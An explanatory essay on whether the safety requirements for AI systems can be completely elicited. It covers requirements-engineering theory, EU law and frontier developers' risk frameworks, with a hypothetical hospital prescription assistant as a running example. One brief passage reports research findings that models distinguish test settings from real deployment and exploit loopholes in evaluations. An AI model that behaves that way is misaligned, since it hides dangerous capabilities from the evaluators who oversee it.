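# Can the safety requirements for an AI system ever be completely elicited?

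## What a safety requirement is, and what it would mean to have them all

A safety requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or must never do, to prevent or limit harm. Railway signals, aircraft, infusion pumps and chemical plants have such requirements, and increasingly AI systems do too. Before they build or release a system, engineers gather its requirements by interviewing the people who will use it, consulting experts, reading regulations and accident reports, and watching the work the system will change. Requirements engineers call this elicitation.

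Software engineers have long asked whether the list of requirements they have when they start building could ever be complete. The question matters for AI because laws and company policies now require developers to identify risks before release, and one of the usual ways to do that is to ask experts and affected people. The answer depends a good deal on what "complete" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

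### From a nurse's remark to a testable requirement

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that drafts prescriptions. The assistant reads the patient's record and proposes a drug and a dose, and a doctor signs the draft or changes it. The stakeholders are everyone who builds, uses, pays for, oversees or is affected by the assistant: doctors, nurses, pharmacists, patients, the hospital's IT department, the software company and the regulator. Real lists of stakeholders get long. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of how developers of the most capable AI systems manage risk, cites a standard whose list for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates.

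In an interview, a nurse on the children's ward mentions that some parents give their child's weight in pounds, and that at night people just type the number in. This fact about the ward becomes a requirement only when an engineer turns it into something that a programmer can build and a tester can check.

The engineer first identifies the hazard, a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Here, the hazard is that the assistant calculates a dose from a weight in the wrong unit. A 20-kilogram child weighs 44 pounds, so if the record holds "44" in a field meant for kilograms, the draft contains 2.2 times the right dose.

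The hazard leads to the requirement that no child receives a dose calculated from a weight in the wrong unit. This requirement is about children and medicine, but the software only receives a number in a field. The engineer therefore also needs a specification, the written description of the software's behaviour that the builders work from. It might read, "If the recorded weight lies outside the normal range for the patient's age, draft no dose and ask for a new measurement." A tester can check this by giving the assistant a thousand records with weights multiplied by 2.2 and counting how many doses it still drafts.

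The specification protects children only if certain things are true of the hospital. The birth dates in the records must be right. When the assistant asks for a new measurement, somebody must actually weigh the child instead of typing the same number again. And a weight in pounds must always look implausible for the child's age. Engineers call these domain assumptions, and the last one is shaky, because a very light ten-year-old entered in pounds can pass for a heavy ten-year-old. The three parts fit together like this:

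specification + domain assumptions ⇒ requirement

If the software meets its specification and the assumptions hold, the requirement holds. (Theorists have built formal definitions of completeness on this relation.) So a team can miss something in more than one place. It may never hear of the pounds, or it may hear of them, write a sensible specification, and overlook the light ten-year-old.

Teams record the hazards they have identified, and how they handle each one, in a hazard log. Besides interviewing people, they can find hazards through hazard analysis, a structured procedure that derives hazards from a description of the system. One classic version, the Hazard and Operability Study, applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a process. Applying "more" to the weight field leads fairly directly to asking what happens when the number is too high, so a careful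 analyst could have found the nurse's hazard without interviewing the nurse.

### Four claims that go by the name of completeness

Suppose the company now tells the hospital that the safety requirements for the assistant are complete. It could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it amounts to for the prescription assistant | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Every hazard that matters is on the list | Any serious hazard, from any cause, that turns up later |
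| Foreseeability | Every hazard that competent people could reasonably have foreseen is on the list | A late hazard that competent people should have seen coming |
| Relative | The team examined every item in a stated model of the system | An item in the model that nobody examined |
| Sufficiency | The list is good enough to go ahead, because the remaining risk is acceptable | Evidence that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level |

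The relative claim is the only one that a team can settle through its own analysis. Say the assistant reads five inputs: age, weight, allergies, current drugs and diagnosis. Each can be missing, wrong, out of date or copied from another patient's record, which makes twenty combinations. A team can check all twenty and prove that it did. But a tired doctor who signs drafts without reading them is not an input, so this method misses that hazard, even though many hospital staff would name it if asked. A list can therefore be complete in the relative sense and still fail the foreseeability test. Ziosi and colleagues cite a related warning from Koessler and Schuett that ready-made taxonomies of AI risk help to reduce blind spots but can also give a misleading sense of completeness.

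The claim that a list covers every hazard is meaningful only if the hazards are specific enough to produce testable requirements. Otherwise, anyone can write a complete list by making it broad enough. For example, "the assistant drafts a harmful prescription" covers every hazard from the hospital assistant's prescriptions, but it is too vague for the builders to act on.

Somebody has to decide whether a requirement was reasonably foreseeable, usually by judging after an accident what a competent team would have noticed before it. Calling a list of requirements sufficient is more a decision about whether to use the system than a description of the list. A hospital might sensibly start using the assistant for adult outpatients despite known gaps in the list, but even a list three times as long might not justify starting at all.

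### What laws, standards and developers ask for

The European Union's AI Act contains the foreseeability claim in nearly those words. Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After release, they must evaluate further risks that show up in monitoring data, so the legislators expected some risks to appear only then.

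Two other paragraphs of Article 9 narrow the duty. One limits it to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A risk that only the hospital could reduce, say by hiring more night staff, arguably falls outside it. The other makes the condition for stopping a claim of sufficiency. Providers must bring the residual risk, meaning what remains after their countermeasures, to a level "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

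Providers do not have to do any of this yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would most likely apply to a prescription assistant that qualifies as a medical device.

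International standards use a similar pair of ideas. The ISO vocabulary that Ziosi and colleagues quote defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks", without specifying how many risks must be found. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals specifically with safety, adds reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations and events. The standards include elicitation from stakeholders and experts as one way to identify risks, alongside the use of existing lists.

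The aim throughout is to reduce risk to an acceptable level, which some older industries define with a number. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a proxy for risk, since it leaves out the likelihood and severity of the harm.

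The EU has a separate code for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, and the legal duties for these models have applied since August 2025. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how signatories should identify "systemic" risks, roughly those that arise from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the caveat that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

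Signatories have to deal with four named risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Beyond these four, they compile their own list under five broad headings, from public health to "society as a whole". To help them, the drafters supplied a catalogue of possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 behavioural tendencies and 13 features of a model's configuration and surroundings. This catalogue is the kind of stated model that a relative claim needs, except that the drafters labelled it "non-exhaustive".

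Consultation has a surprisingly modest role. Expert panels and interviews with lay people are the last two of eight example methods for gathering background information on a risk, after web searches, literature reviews and incident databases. The wording makes both optional at that step, but open-ended testing is mandatory, and its stated purpose includes finding "unexpected behaviours". The drafters would have had little reason to require such testing if they had thought developers could list everything in advance.

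Signatories must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the track record of similar assessments and for "under-elicitation", among other things. AI developers use "eliciting" to mean the technical work of getting a model to show everything it can do, which is different from eliciting requirements from people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the procedure as one that developers repeat until the risk is acceptable across all identified risks, so the condition for stopping doesn't cover risks they haven't identified.

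Developers set even less ambitious goals in their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Its definition "currently addresses" four categories, the same four that are named in the code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is older but still in use, tracks three areas of capability. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation, and most of its risk levels for loss of control, as exploratory. It also treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

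Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is openly selective. The company writes that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive". In context, that remark concerns regulatory obligations, but the next sentence limits the policy to the most central measures against the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most. The first Anthropic's *Risk Report*|

 under the third version of this policy likewise deals with "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Anthropic adds that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are only two cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and the other ten may word things differently.

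None of these texts claims or demands a complete list of hazards. The laws and standards call for the foreseeable ones, the developers pick out the most severe, and all of them allow a release if the remaining risk is judged acceptable.

The missing hazards still matter to the weaker claims. Suppose the hospital's log holds 40 hazards, which together cause an estimated one serious injury per 100,000 prescriptions, and the hospital is prepared to accept two. The overall risk is acceptable only if all the hazards outside the log add no more than one. Nobody can read that figure off the log, so anyone who calls the overall residual risk acceptable is also guessing about what the log leaves out.

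The foreseeability claim has a similar weak point in recall, the share of the existing items that a person, team or method found. If competent people could have foreseen 60 hazards and the interviews brought out 45, recall is 75 percent and the claim is false, even if the participants felt the interviews were thorough.

### Four ways to miss a hazard

Suppose the assistant goes into use and four patients come to harm. In each case the design failed to prevent something it should have, but the cases differ in what people knew before the release.

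One patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin because their doctor recorded the allergy in a free-text note, which the assistant does not read. The company had listed this hazard in its log and marked it "fix before release", but released the assistant with the entry still open.

A child receives 2.2 times the right dose because a weight in pounds was treated as kilograms. The night nurses had known for years about weights being recorded in pounds, but in this version of the story the engineers interviewed only the day shift. The hazard was known to someone but not recorded. It would also count as known but unrecorded if a nurse had mentioned it and the interviewer had left it out of the notes as a matter for staff training.

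The third patient gets a drug that clashes with one she already takes. According to the hospital's IT manual, a patient's drug list can appear empty for up to an hour during a transfer between wards. The assistant checks for clashes against that list, according to its design document. Nobody had read the two documents side by side, so nobody knew of the hazard, but it was derivable from them, and a team working through "current drugs: missing" would have found it.

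The last patient is harmed by an interaction between two drugs that no trial or textbook had reported. The assistant happens to favour this pair, hundreds of patients receive it within a few months, and a pattern appears. No interview could have revealed the hazard, because nobody could have known about it before use. Someone could have written "unknown interactions may exist" in the log, which would have been a good reason to monitor patients, but the builders still would not have known which pair to avoid.

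One can sort a real case by asking three questions in order. Was the hazard in the log? If not, did anyone connected with the system know of it? If not, could engineers have inferred it from the facts available before release, using methods they already had? A hazard counts as unknowable only if the answer to all three is no.

The classes bear differently on whether elicitation can be complete. The penicillin case is not evidence against elicitation, because elicitation had worked there. The pounds and the empty drug list show that one team fell short, and better interviews or a more systematic analysis might have caught both. Only the unknown interaction counts against the possibility of any team producing a complete list.

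In practice the evidence for the answers is often poor. After an accident, the reasoning that would have predicted it looks short, so investigators may call a hazard derivable when no real team would have derived it. Companies have an incentive to call every surprise unforeseeable, and a gap in the records does not prove that nobody knew. Late discovery is also little evidence that nobody could have known earlier. Engineers call a requirement emergent when it becomes visible only as people build, test or use the system. The weights in pounds might well emerge in the first week of use, even though the night nurses could have named them a year earlier.

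With AI models, even the boundary between testing and use has become less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The EU code already lists a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated as a source of risk, but developers may still learn only from use what a particular model will do outside testing.

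## What theory says about complete specifications

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have proposed several exact definitions of a complete specification. Each is a version of the relative claim, in which an engineer picks a model, a list of goals or a set of rules and then shows that the specification covers it. The definitions differ mainly in how much of the world outside the software they include. In *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, Ladkin and Sieker (2014) compared several of them for safety-critical software and concluded that somebody always has to choose the criteria. They knew of no proof that the different sets of criteria are equivalent, so a specification that passes one set may fail another.

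### Tidy documents and defined responses

The least ambitious definition of completeness concerns only the document itself. In its recommended practice for software requirements, the engineering association IEEE (1998) asks writers to label every figure and table, resolve every reference, and define all terms and units of measure. It counts any document that says "to be determined" as incomplete. A clerk could check most of this, and Meyer, in *Are my requirements complete?*, calls it a bureaucratic notion of completeness. Still, a rule about units would have made someone write "kilograms" next to "weight" in the prescription assistant's specification, and might have led them to ask whether everyone on the ward uses kilograms.

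IEEE also wants the document to include all significant requirements, which Meyer dismisses as a tautology. He prefers its remaining criterion, that authors define the software's response to every realizable class of input in every realizable class of situation. This covers invalid inputs as well as valid ones. (IEEE has since replaced the document with a newer standard, but Meyer still considers the old one the better reference.)

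Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, worked out what this means for software that controls physical equipment. They describe the software as a state machine, a model that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, lists the conditions for such a machine to be robust:

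- Every state has a defined behaviour for every possible input.
- The conditions for leaving a state, joined by "or", are always true, so some transition always applies.
- Every state has a defined behaviour for when no input arrives within a given time.

Suppose the assistant is waiting for a child's new weight. It drafts a dose if the weight is plausible and asks again if it isn't. These instructions don't cover the case where the nurse is called away and nobody enters a weight. The timeout rule requires the engineers to decide what happens to the child if the prescription is still waiting at midnight.

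The researchers started in the mid-1980s with 26 criteria for a complete specification, and by 2000 they had nearly 60. Many of the later criteria concern how people interact with computers, including cases where an operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in. So a specification that met all the criteria in 1990 could have failed to meet the criteria of 2000, even if it had stayed the same.

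Leveson also warns that the robustness rules don't guarantee that engineers have stated all their assumptions about the environment. TCAS II, a system that helps airliners avoid mid-air collisions, is an example. Leveson and a colleague checked its requirements for completeness and consistency, yet Ladkin and Sieker point out that it has properties that allow it to contribute to a collision.

### A full table with a missing column

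For example, suppose the engineers decide that the assistant's response depends on ten yes/no conditions, such as whether the record contains a weight, whether that weight is normal for the patient's age, and whether the patient is allergic to the drug. These have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The engineers can write a table with one row and response per combination, then have a program confirm that no cell is blank. Say 300 rows end in "draft a dose" and the other 724 in "draft nothing and alert the doctor".

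Nobody named an eleventh condition, whether someone typed the weight in pounds. With that condition, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 situations, so each row covers two of them, one in kilograms and one in pounds, and gives the same response for both. This does little harm in the 724 rows that produce no dose. But if the dose depends on weight, each of the other 300 rows includes a situation in which the assistant drafts 2.2 times the right amount. One of those rows covers the light ten-year-old whose weight in pounds looks normal.

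The program that looks for blank cells reports 1,024 out of 1,024 whether or not the team has named every condition that matters. If the team had missed five yes-or-no conditions, each row of the full table would stand for 32 situations.

Engineers often add a default row such as "in any other case, draft nothing". This is good practice, but the software can apply it only if it can detect that the case differs from those in the other rows. A record with "44" in the weight field matches an ordinary row, so the software doesn't apply the default.

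### Rules that answer every question

A table works when the number of cases is fixed. Software that keeps a history can go through an unlimited number of sequences, so engineers describe it with general rules instead. In 1978 John Guttag and Jim Horning defined what it means for such rules to be "sufficiently complete". Meyer explains their definition with a point that moves along a line. One can create a point at the origin, move it by a whole number of steps, and ask for its position, x. Two rules describe all of this:

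x(new) = 0

x(move(p, m)) = x(p) + m

The rules are sufficiently complete if they give an answer to every properly formed question about a position. For example, if a new point moves 3 steps right and then 5 steps left, the second rule makes its final position its position before the last move, minus 5. By the same rule, that earlier position is the new point's starting position plus 3. By the first rule, a new point is at 0, so the answer is −2. A general proof is similar. Each use of the second rule removes one move, and any question contains a finite number of moves, so the calculation always reaches a new point. Without the first rule, the calculation could not be finished, and the specification would be incomplete.

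Sufficient completeness is undecidable in general, which means that no single procedure can correctly determine whether any given specification of this kind is complete. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular specification is complete, and Meyer says that this proof is usually not too hard. Nipkow and Weikum (1983), in *A Decidability Result about Sufficient-Completeness of Axiomatically Specified Abstract Data Types*, proved that a checking procedure exists for a restricted class of specifications, roughly those whose rules have a simple form and always simplify an expression to the same final result.

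The more important limit appears when Meyer restricts his point to positions between −4 and +4. Suppose the point is a crane's trolley on a rail that runs from −4 to +4. The two rules were sufficiently complete before anyone mentioned the ends of the rail, and they gave an exact position for a trolley that had moved 50 steps. No one could have told from the rules alone that a safety requirement was missing.

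Meyer advises drawing a grid with every command on one side and every question one can ask the system on the other, then filling in how each command affects each answer. For the assistant, one command is "correct the patient's weight" and one question is "what is the dose in the unsigned draft?" If the specification doesn't cover whether the dose changes when a nurse corrects the weight before the draft is signed, an engineer can find that gap without talking to anyone on the ward.

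### Bringing the world into the definition

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson moved the definition out of the software altogether. In requirements work, Zave writes, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". For Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, a requirement is a condition on the environment, while a specification contains enough for programmers to build the machine without knowing anything more about that environment. The relation from the hospital example then becomes a test of whether the engineers have finished:

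S, W ⊢ R

Here S is the specification, W the domain assumptions and R the requirements, and ⊢ means that one can prove R from S and W. Zave says the framework lets one determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully.

van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, use a nuclear power plant to show why both S and W are needed. An emergency system should inject coolant when water pressure falls too low, except during normal start-up and cool-down. The software can't tell whether the plant is starting up, so an operator has to press a "block" button when that phase begins and a "reset" button when it ends. A proof that the plant behaves correctly therefore depends partly on the program and partly on a person remembering to press a button.

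People can still come to harm even if the proof is valid. W may be false because the operator forgot. R may leave out an important requirement, which nobody will then have tried to prove. If S and W contradict each other, every statement follows from them, so a proof of R is worthless. Contradictions are easy to miss in long documents written in ordinary language. Ladkin and Sieker quote Jackson's account of an aircraft flight guidance system whose requirements were supposed to be complete, unambiguous and consistent. When engineers checked them against a formal model, they had to change almost all of the requirements.

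### Looking for ways to break a goal

The usual problem with W is optimism, since people tend to describe the world as it is when things go well. To correct this, obstacle analysis has the analyst suppose that each goal or assumption fails and work out what could have caused the failure. In these terms, a hazard is an obstacle to a safety goal.

The formal definition comes from an earlier paper, van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. Let G be a goal and Dom the set of known facts about the domain. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

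O, Dom ⊨ ¬G  and  O, Dom ⊭ false

The first part says that if O happens, the known facts imply that the goal fails. The second says that O is consistent with those facts, so analysts don't waste time on impossible events. A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete for the domain if

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

In words, if none of the listed obstacles happens, the goal is certain to be met.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this condition with an example that Jackson based on a real aircraft incident. The goal is to let pilots use reverse thrust whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The software enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning, so it meets the goal only if the wheels always turn when the plane is moving on the runway. The analysts know that the wheels turn only if they are out, nothing is blocking them, and the plane isn't aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). Negating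 each of these conditions gives an obstacle.

The set of three obstacles is provably complete if and only if Dom includes a fourth statement, that the wheels of a plane moving on the runway will turn if none of those three things is wrong. But this statement is a claim that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning, and an engineer who has thought about water but never about ice might well accept it. The logic is sound, so any doubt about completeness is doubt about this one line of the domain description.

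Software can do much of this work. In *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2012) built a tool that searches a model of the system for a sequence of events that violates the goal. A second program compares that sequence with a successful one and proposes the obstacle that explains the difference. An engineer picks the obstacles that seem likely and severe, and adds any other domain facts that come to mind. The tool then assumes those obstacles don't happen and searches again, until it can't find another violation. Alrajeh and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, the process ends with a set of obstacles that is complete relative to the domain facts.

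In their teaching example, a train must stop at a red signal. The tool finds two obstacles, a driver who ignores the signal and a signal that the driver can't see, and reports that the set is complete. It misses brake failure, which would also send the train past the signal, because the model includes only the train, the signal and the driver.

The tool did better on a serious case, the London Ambulance Service's dispatching system, whose failures had led to a public inquiry. Alrajeh and colleagues report that it found every obstacle that earlier researchers had derived by hand, plus some they had missed. One of the missed obstacles was related to a failure in the inquiry's report, in which ambulances didn't reach incidents because they had been allocated incorrectly. This is good evidence that a hazard can be derivable even when no expert has derived it. It is weaker evidence about what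 the tool would have found before the failures, because the researchers who wrote the domain description already had the published accounts of what went wrong. STPA, a hazard analysis based on a system's control actions, also depends on the model that analysts give it.

### Four arguments that no list can be complete

Under the definitions above, relative completeness is achievable, but it does not imply absolute completeness. There are also several arguments that absolute completeness is impossible.

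One objection is that checking whether a specification is complete leads to a regress. Meyer asks, "complete with respect to what?" The check would require a fuller description of everything the stakeholders want and the environment imposes, and then someone would have to check that description too. Meyer accepts that this objection is correct in principle.

Jackson replies, in a passage Ladkin and Sieker quote at length, that the developer should stop at the limits of the customer's authority. In his example, the customer is the visitor admissions manager of a private zoo, who needs software for a coin-operated turnstile. A developer who keeps asking "why?" will soon be wondering whether the owners should demolish the zoo and build houses. The manager can't decide that, so it is out of scope. But the manager is responsible for how visitors are treated at the gate, so the developer has to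 think about how visitors behave. A teacher with twenty children will probably put in forty coins as fast as possible while the children go through, and software that expects two coins and then one visitor will fail.

This is a sensible way to define a job, but it works less well for safety, because the causes of harm can extend beyond any one party's authority. The hospital's IT department may have ordered the prescription assistant but have no say over night staffing, and a short-staffed ward is one reason a wrong weight might go unnoticed.

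The regress shows that nobody can certify absolute completeness by comparing one description with another. A team might have every hazard on its list without being able to prove it. The regress does stop where people have invented the whole domain. Chess has a rulebook that settles which moves are legal, so a specification for a program that checks moves can be complete without qualification, but hospitals have no such rulebook.

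The second argument is that the environment is open. An unlimited number of things can happen on a ward, so engineers can't write them all down. Leveson calls absolute completeness "probably unattainable" for most specifications, because the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. Ladkin and Sieker say completeness would take perfect foresight.

One requirement can cover an unlimited number of circumstances, even though nobody can list them all. If an infusion pump holds 10 millilitres, a single filling can't deliver more than that, so the designers can limit the size of an overdose without foreseeing its cause. An unlimited number of circumstances therefore doesn't prove that a list of requirements must be incomplete, although it makes completeness very hard to achieve where no such physical limit exists. It does make it impossible to name every specific cause in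 advance, because some causes don't exist yet, such as an interaction with a drug that chemists will invent in 2030.

Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, gave a third argument. Software that people use in the real world becomes part of that world, so installing it changes the conditions its designers relied on. Doctors may start by checking every draft from the assistant. After six months of good drafts they may check far fewer, and new doctors may never learn the usual doses. The assumption that doctors check every draft, which was true at release, would then be false because the assistant worked well.

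In 1982, William Swartout and Robert Balzer made a related argument about the time before release. They used the design of a package-sorting system to argue that engineers can't settle what a system should do before they decide how it will do it. Ladkin and Sieker find this convincing, but point out that Swartout and Balzer gave plausible reasons rather than a formal proof. To prove that something can't be done, one has to show that one has thought of every possible case. Ladkin and Sieker remark that hazard analysts face the same problem.

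Ladkin and Sieker nevertheless defend listing hazards before designing the software. Software harms people only through the equipment it controls, and engineers can describe what that equipment might do without mentioning software. For example, a pump can deliver too much or too little, whatever program runs it. As they say, this defence assumes that the first hazard analysis was complete. IEC 61508, the safety standard they are discussing, however, calls for a further analysis if later decisions may change the basis of earlier ones.

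Lehman's argument doesn't prove that a complete specification is impossible either, because people can predict some reactions. A team that knows how people come to trust automation could write "doctors will check fewer drafts over time" into its assumptions and design for it. But Lehman does show that a list that is complete on release day may be missing something a year later, so the team has to keep checking whether its assumptions still hold.

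The last argument is about tacit knowledge, which is what people know but don't or can't say. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown knowns*, add a fourth class to former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. An unknown known is something that someone, such as a customer, knows but the engineer doesn't hear about. Alistair Sutcliffe and Pete Sawyer later used all four classes to compare elicitation techniques.

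For the prescription assistant, a known known is a requirement in the specification. A known unknown is an entry marked "to be determined", which IEEE allows if the entry includes why the answer is missing, what must be done to settle it, who will do it and by when. The night nurses' knowledge about pounds is an unknown known. The new drug interaction and the drug list that appears empty during transfers are both unknown unknowns, although the engineers could have worked out the second from two documents. The framework sorts requirements by who knows them, so it doesn't distinguish requirements that could have been derived from those that nobody could have known.

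Tacit knowledge makes interviews unreliable, though experiments are needed to show how unreliable. It doesn't make a complete list impossible, since an engineer who spends a night on the ward may see what no nurse thought to mention. A requirement can also rely on knowledge that it doesn't put into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a child looks wrong without being able to say how, but the engineers can still require that a nurse see the child before each dose and be able to stop the dose.

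### The list that is complete because it is vague

A quick reply to all four arguments is that the hazard log covers everything if it ends with the line "any other way of causing harm".

In obstacle analysis, a list of obstacles to a goal is complete if the goal is met whenever none of them occurs. By this definition, a list containing only the obstacle "G fails" is complete for any goal G, and writing it requires no knowledge of the domain.

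A list of obstacles to a goal is guaranteed to be complete if it includes the goal's negation, but nobody can estimate the probability of such a general obstacle or write a test for it. In one of van Lamsweerde and Letier's examples, a library's goal is to satisfy every request for a book eventually. The negation is that somebody requests a book and never gets it, which is a valid obstacle but gives the librarian no idea what to do. A more specific obstacle is that every time a copy comes back, another borrower takes it first. The librarian can estimate how often that happens and start a waiting list. But replacing the negation with this obstacle removes the guarantee, because a request could also fail if the library has lost its only copy.

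To restore the guarantee, the analyst has to know every way in which a request can fail, which requires another statement like the one about the aircraft's wheels. Covering every failure at the broadest level requires no knowledge of the domain, but each step towards something specific enough to build or test requires more. This is why van Lamsweerde and Letier advise analysts to look for obstacles to the most detailed goals, those that a single person, device or program can carry out. They want the search to be exhaustive for safety goals, but they also recommend using a cost-benefit analysis to decide when to stop.

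A catch-all line may also make people feel that there is nothing left to consider. Leveson describes experiments in which people who received an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who received none, because they treated the description as complete. Both experts and novices made this mistake. Baruch Fischhoff, who ran one such experiment with fault trees (diagrams of the possible causes of a failure), attributed it to "out of sight, out of mind", and a catch-all line doesn't show people the specific causes either.

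### When nobody wrote the behaviour down

All of these definitions assume that somebody has written down what the software should do. Developers of a language model write the training program and choose the data, but they don't write the rules that produce each answer. The definitions therefore can't establish the same things about a language model as they can about software written to a specification.

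A language model automatically passes the test of having a response for every input, because it produces some output for whatever text it receives, but that output may be wrong. To specify the right outputs, engineers would have to divide the possible inputs into classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts that are 100 fragments long. Free text also has no clear line between valid and invalid inputs. "My son weighs 44 and has an ear infection" is grammatical English, but it is missing the unit of weight, like the record on the ward.

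In one sense a trained model does come with a complete description, since its numerical parameters determine how it responds. This is close to Leveson's remark about the thing itself. But a specification has to define what the model should do, and the parameters describe only what it does. Without a usable S, engineers can't prove R, so they test samples instead. If the assistant drafts 10,000 test prescriptions with no dangerous error, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the test cases are a random sample of the kind the hospital will see, which is another domain assumption. At a million prescriptions a year, that rate would still allow up to 300 dangerous drafts.

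A product without a fixed purpose creates a separate problem. IEEE describes a requirements specification as one for software that performs "certain functions in a specific environment", and a general-purpose chatbot has neither. Obstacle analysis requires a goal to negate, but the developer doesn't know what most users will want. Jackson's advice to stop at the limit of the customer's authority doesn't help much when there are millions of customers with different jobs and responsibilities. Developers can still write prohibitions that apply to every use, such as never helping anyone build a chemical weapon, but these tend to be broad and need a lot of refining before anyone can test them.

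A hospital that builds the same model into a prescription assistant can again use much of the old framework, because the system now has a goal, a ward where it will be used, and people to ask about its requirements. The hospital's engineers can also put an ordinary program between the model and the doctor to block any draft above the maximum dose for the child. They can specify that program fully and prove that no draft above the calculated limit gets through, whatever the model produces. But the program calculates the limit from the child's weight, so the limit could be too high if someone enters the weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

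## Experiments on how much interviews and other techniques bring out

Engineers on a real project can't calculate the recall of their interviews, because nobody knows how many hazards there are to find. To measure recall, researchers write a description of an invented small company, list everything in it, and train someone to play the client. An analyst who hasn't seen the list interviews the client and writes a report, and the researchers count how many of the listed items it contains. This gives a true recall figure, but only relative to the researchers' own list.

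The client in such an experiment knows every item, so anything missing from the report was known but not recorded. These experiments can therefore show how much is left out when a cooperative client has all the answers, but they can't show that some requirements are unknowable.

### Half an hour with a client who knows everything

Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024), in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, brought together experiments they had run since 2007 with 134 analysts, most of them master's students in Madrid. The experiments used two invented clients. One ran a battery recycling plant, a business the analysts didn't know, and the other wanted a messaging app, which was familiar to them. The researchers listed 51 elements for the plant (15 requirements, 24 concepts such as "battery" and "shredder", and 12 processes such as separating the batteries) and 54 for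 the app. In the main experiments, each analyst could ask the client anything for 30 minutes and then usually had 90 minutes to write a report in any format.

On average, the reports contained about 42 percent of the elements for the plant and 35 percent for the app, even though the app was the more familiar subject. Aranda and colleagues hypothesize that the reports captured less about the app because its processes were more complicated.

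The analysts mostly missed the same parts of the plant, so a second and third analyst would have filled fewer gaps than if each had missed a different part. Of the 88 analysts who interviewed a client about the plant, 85 reported batteries, 84 machines, and 81 the step that separates the batteries. Only 7 reported mercury and 5 the incinerator.

Only one analyst in 88 wrote down that the system has to shut down the distiller when the distillation time runs out, which looks a lot like a safety requirement. The other automatic shutdowns, which stop a machine when its output bin is full, each appeared in 28 to 42 reports. Recall calculated from the published counts was 47 percent for concepts and 44 percent for processes, but only 30 percent for requirements, so the analysts described the plant more completely than they described what the software had to do.

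The elements that most analysts found are clustered around a few central things, such as the battery and the machine. Aranda and colleagues think that analysts start with whatever matters most to the business, follow the connections outwards, and rarely jump to a part of the subject with no obvious link to what they have just heard. This is also a hypothesis, but if it's right, it's a problem for safety work, because a hazard can easily lie at the edge of a subject. An interview about the prescription assistant would probably start with drugs and doses and might never reach the scales on the children's ward.

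Clustering also makes extra analysts less useful. If every element had a 42 percent chance of appearing in any one report, ten analysts working independently would all miss a given element less than once in 200 attempts. But if each analyst had only a one in 88 chance of reporting the distiller's timer, all ten would miss it nearly nine times out of ten. Uneven odds like these also distort statistical estimates of what several teams together have missed. Interviewing the same client again may not help much either, since the same researchers found in earlier work that consecutive interviews tended not to turn up new elements.

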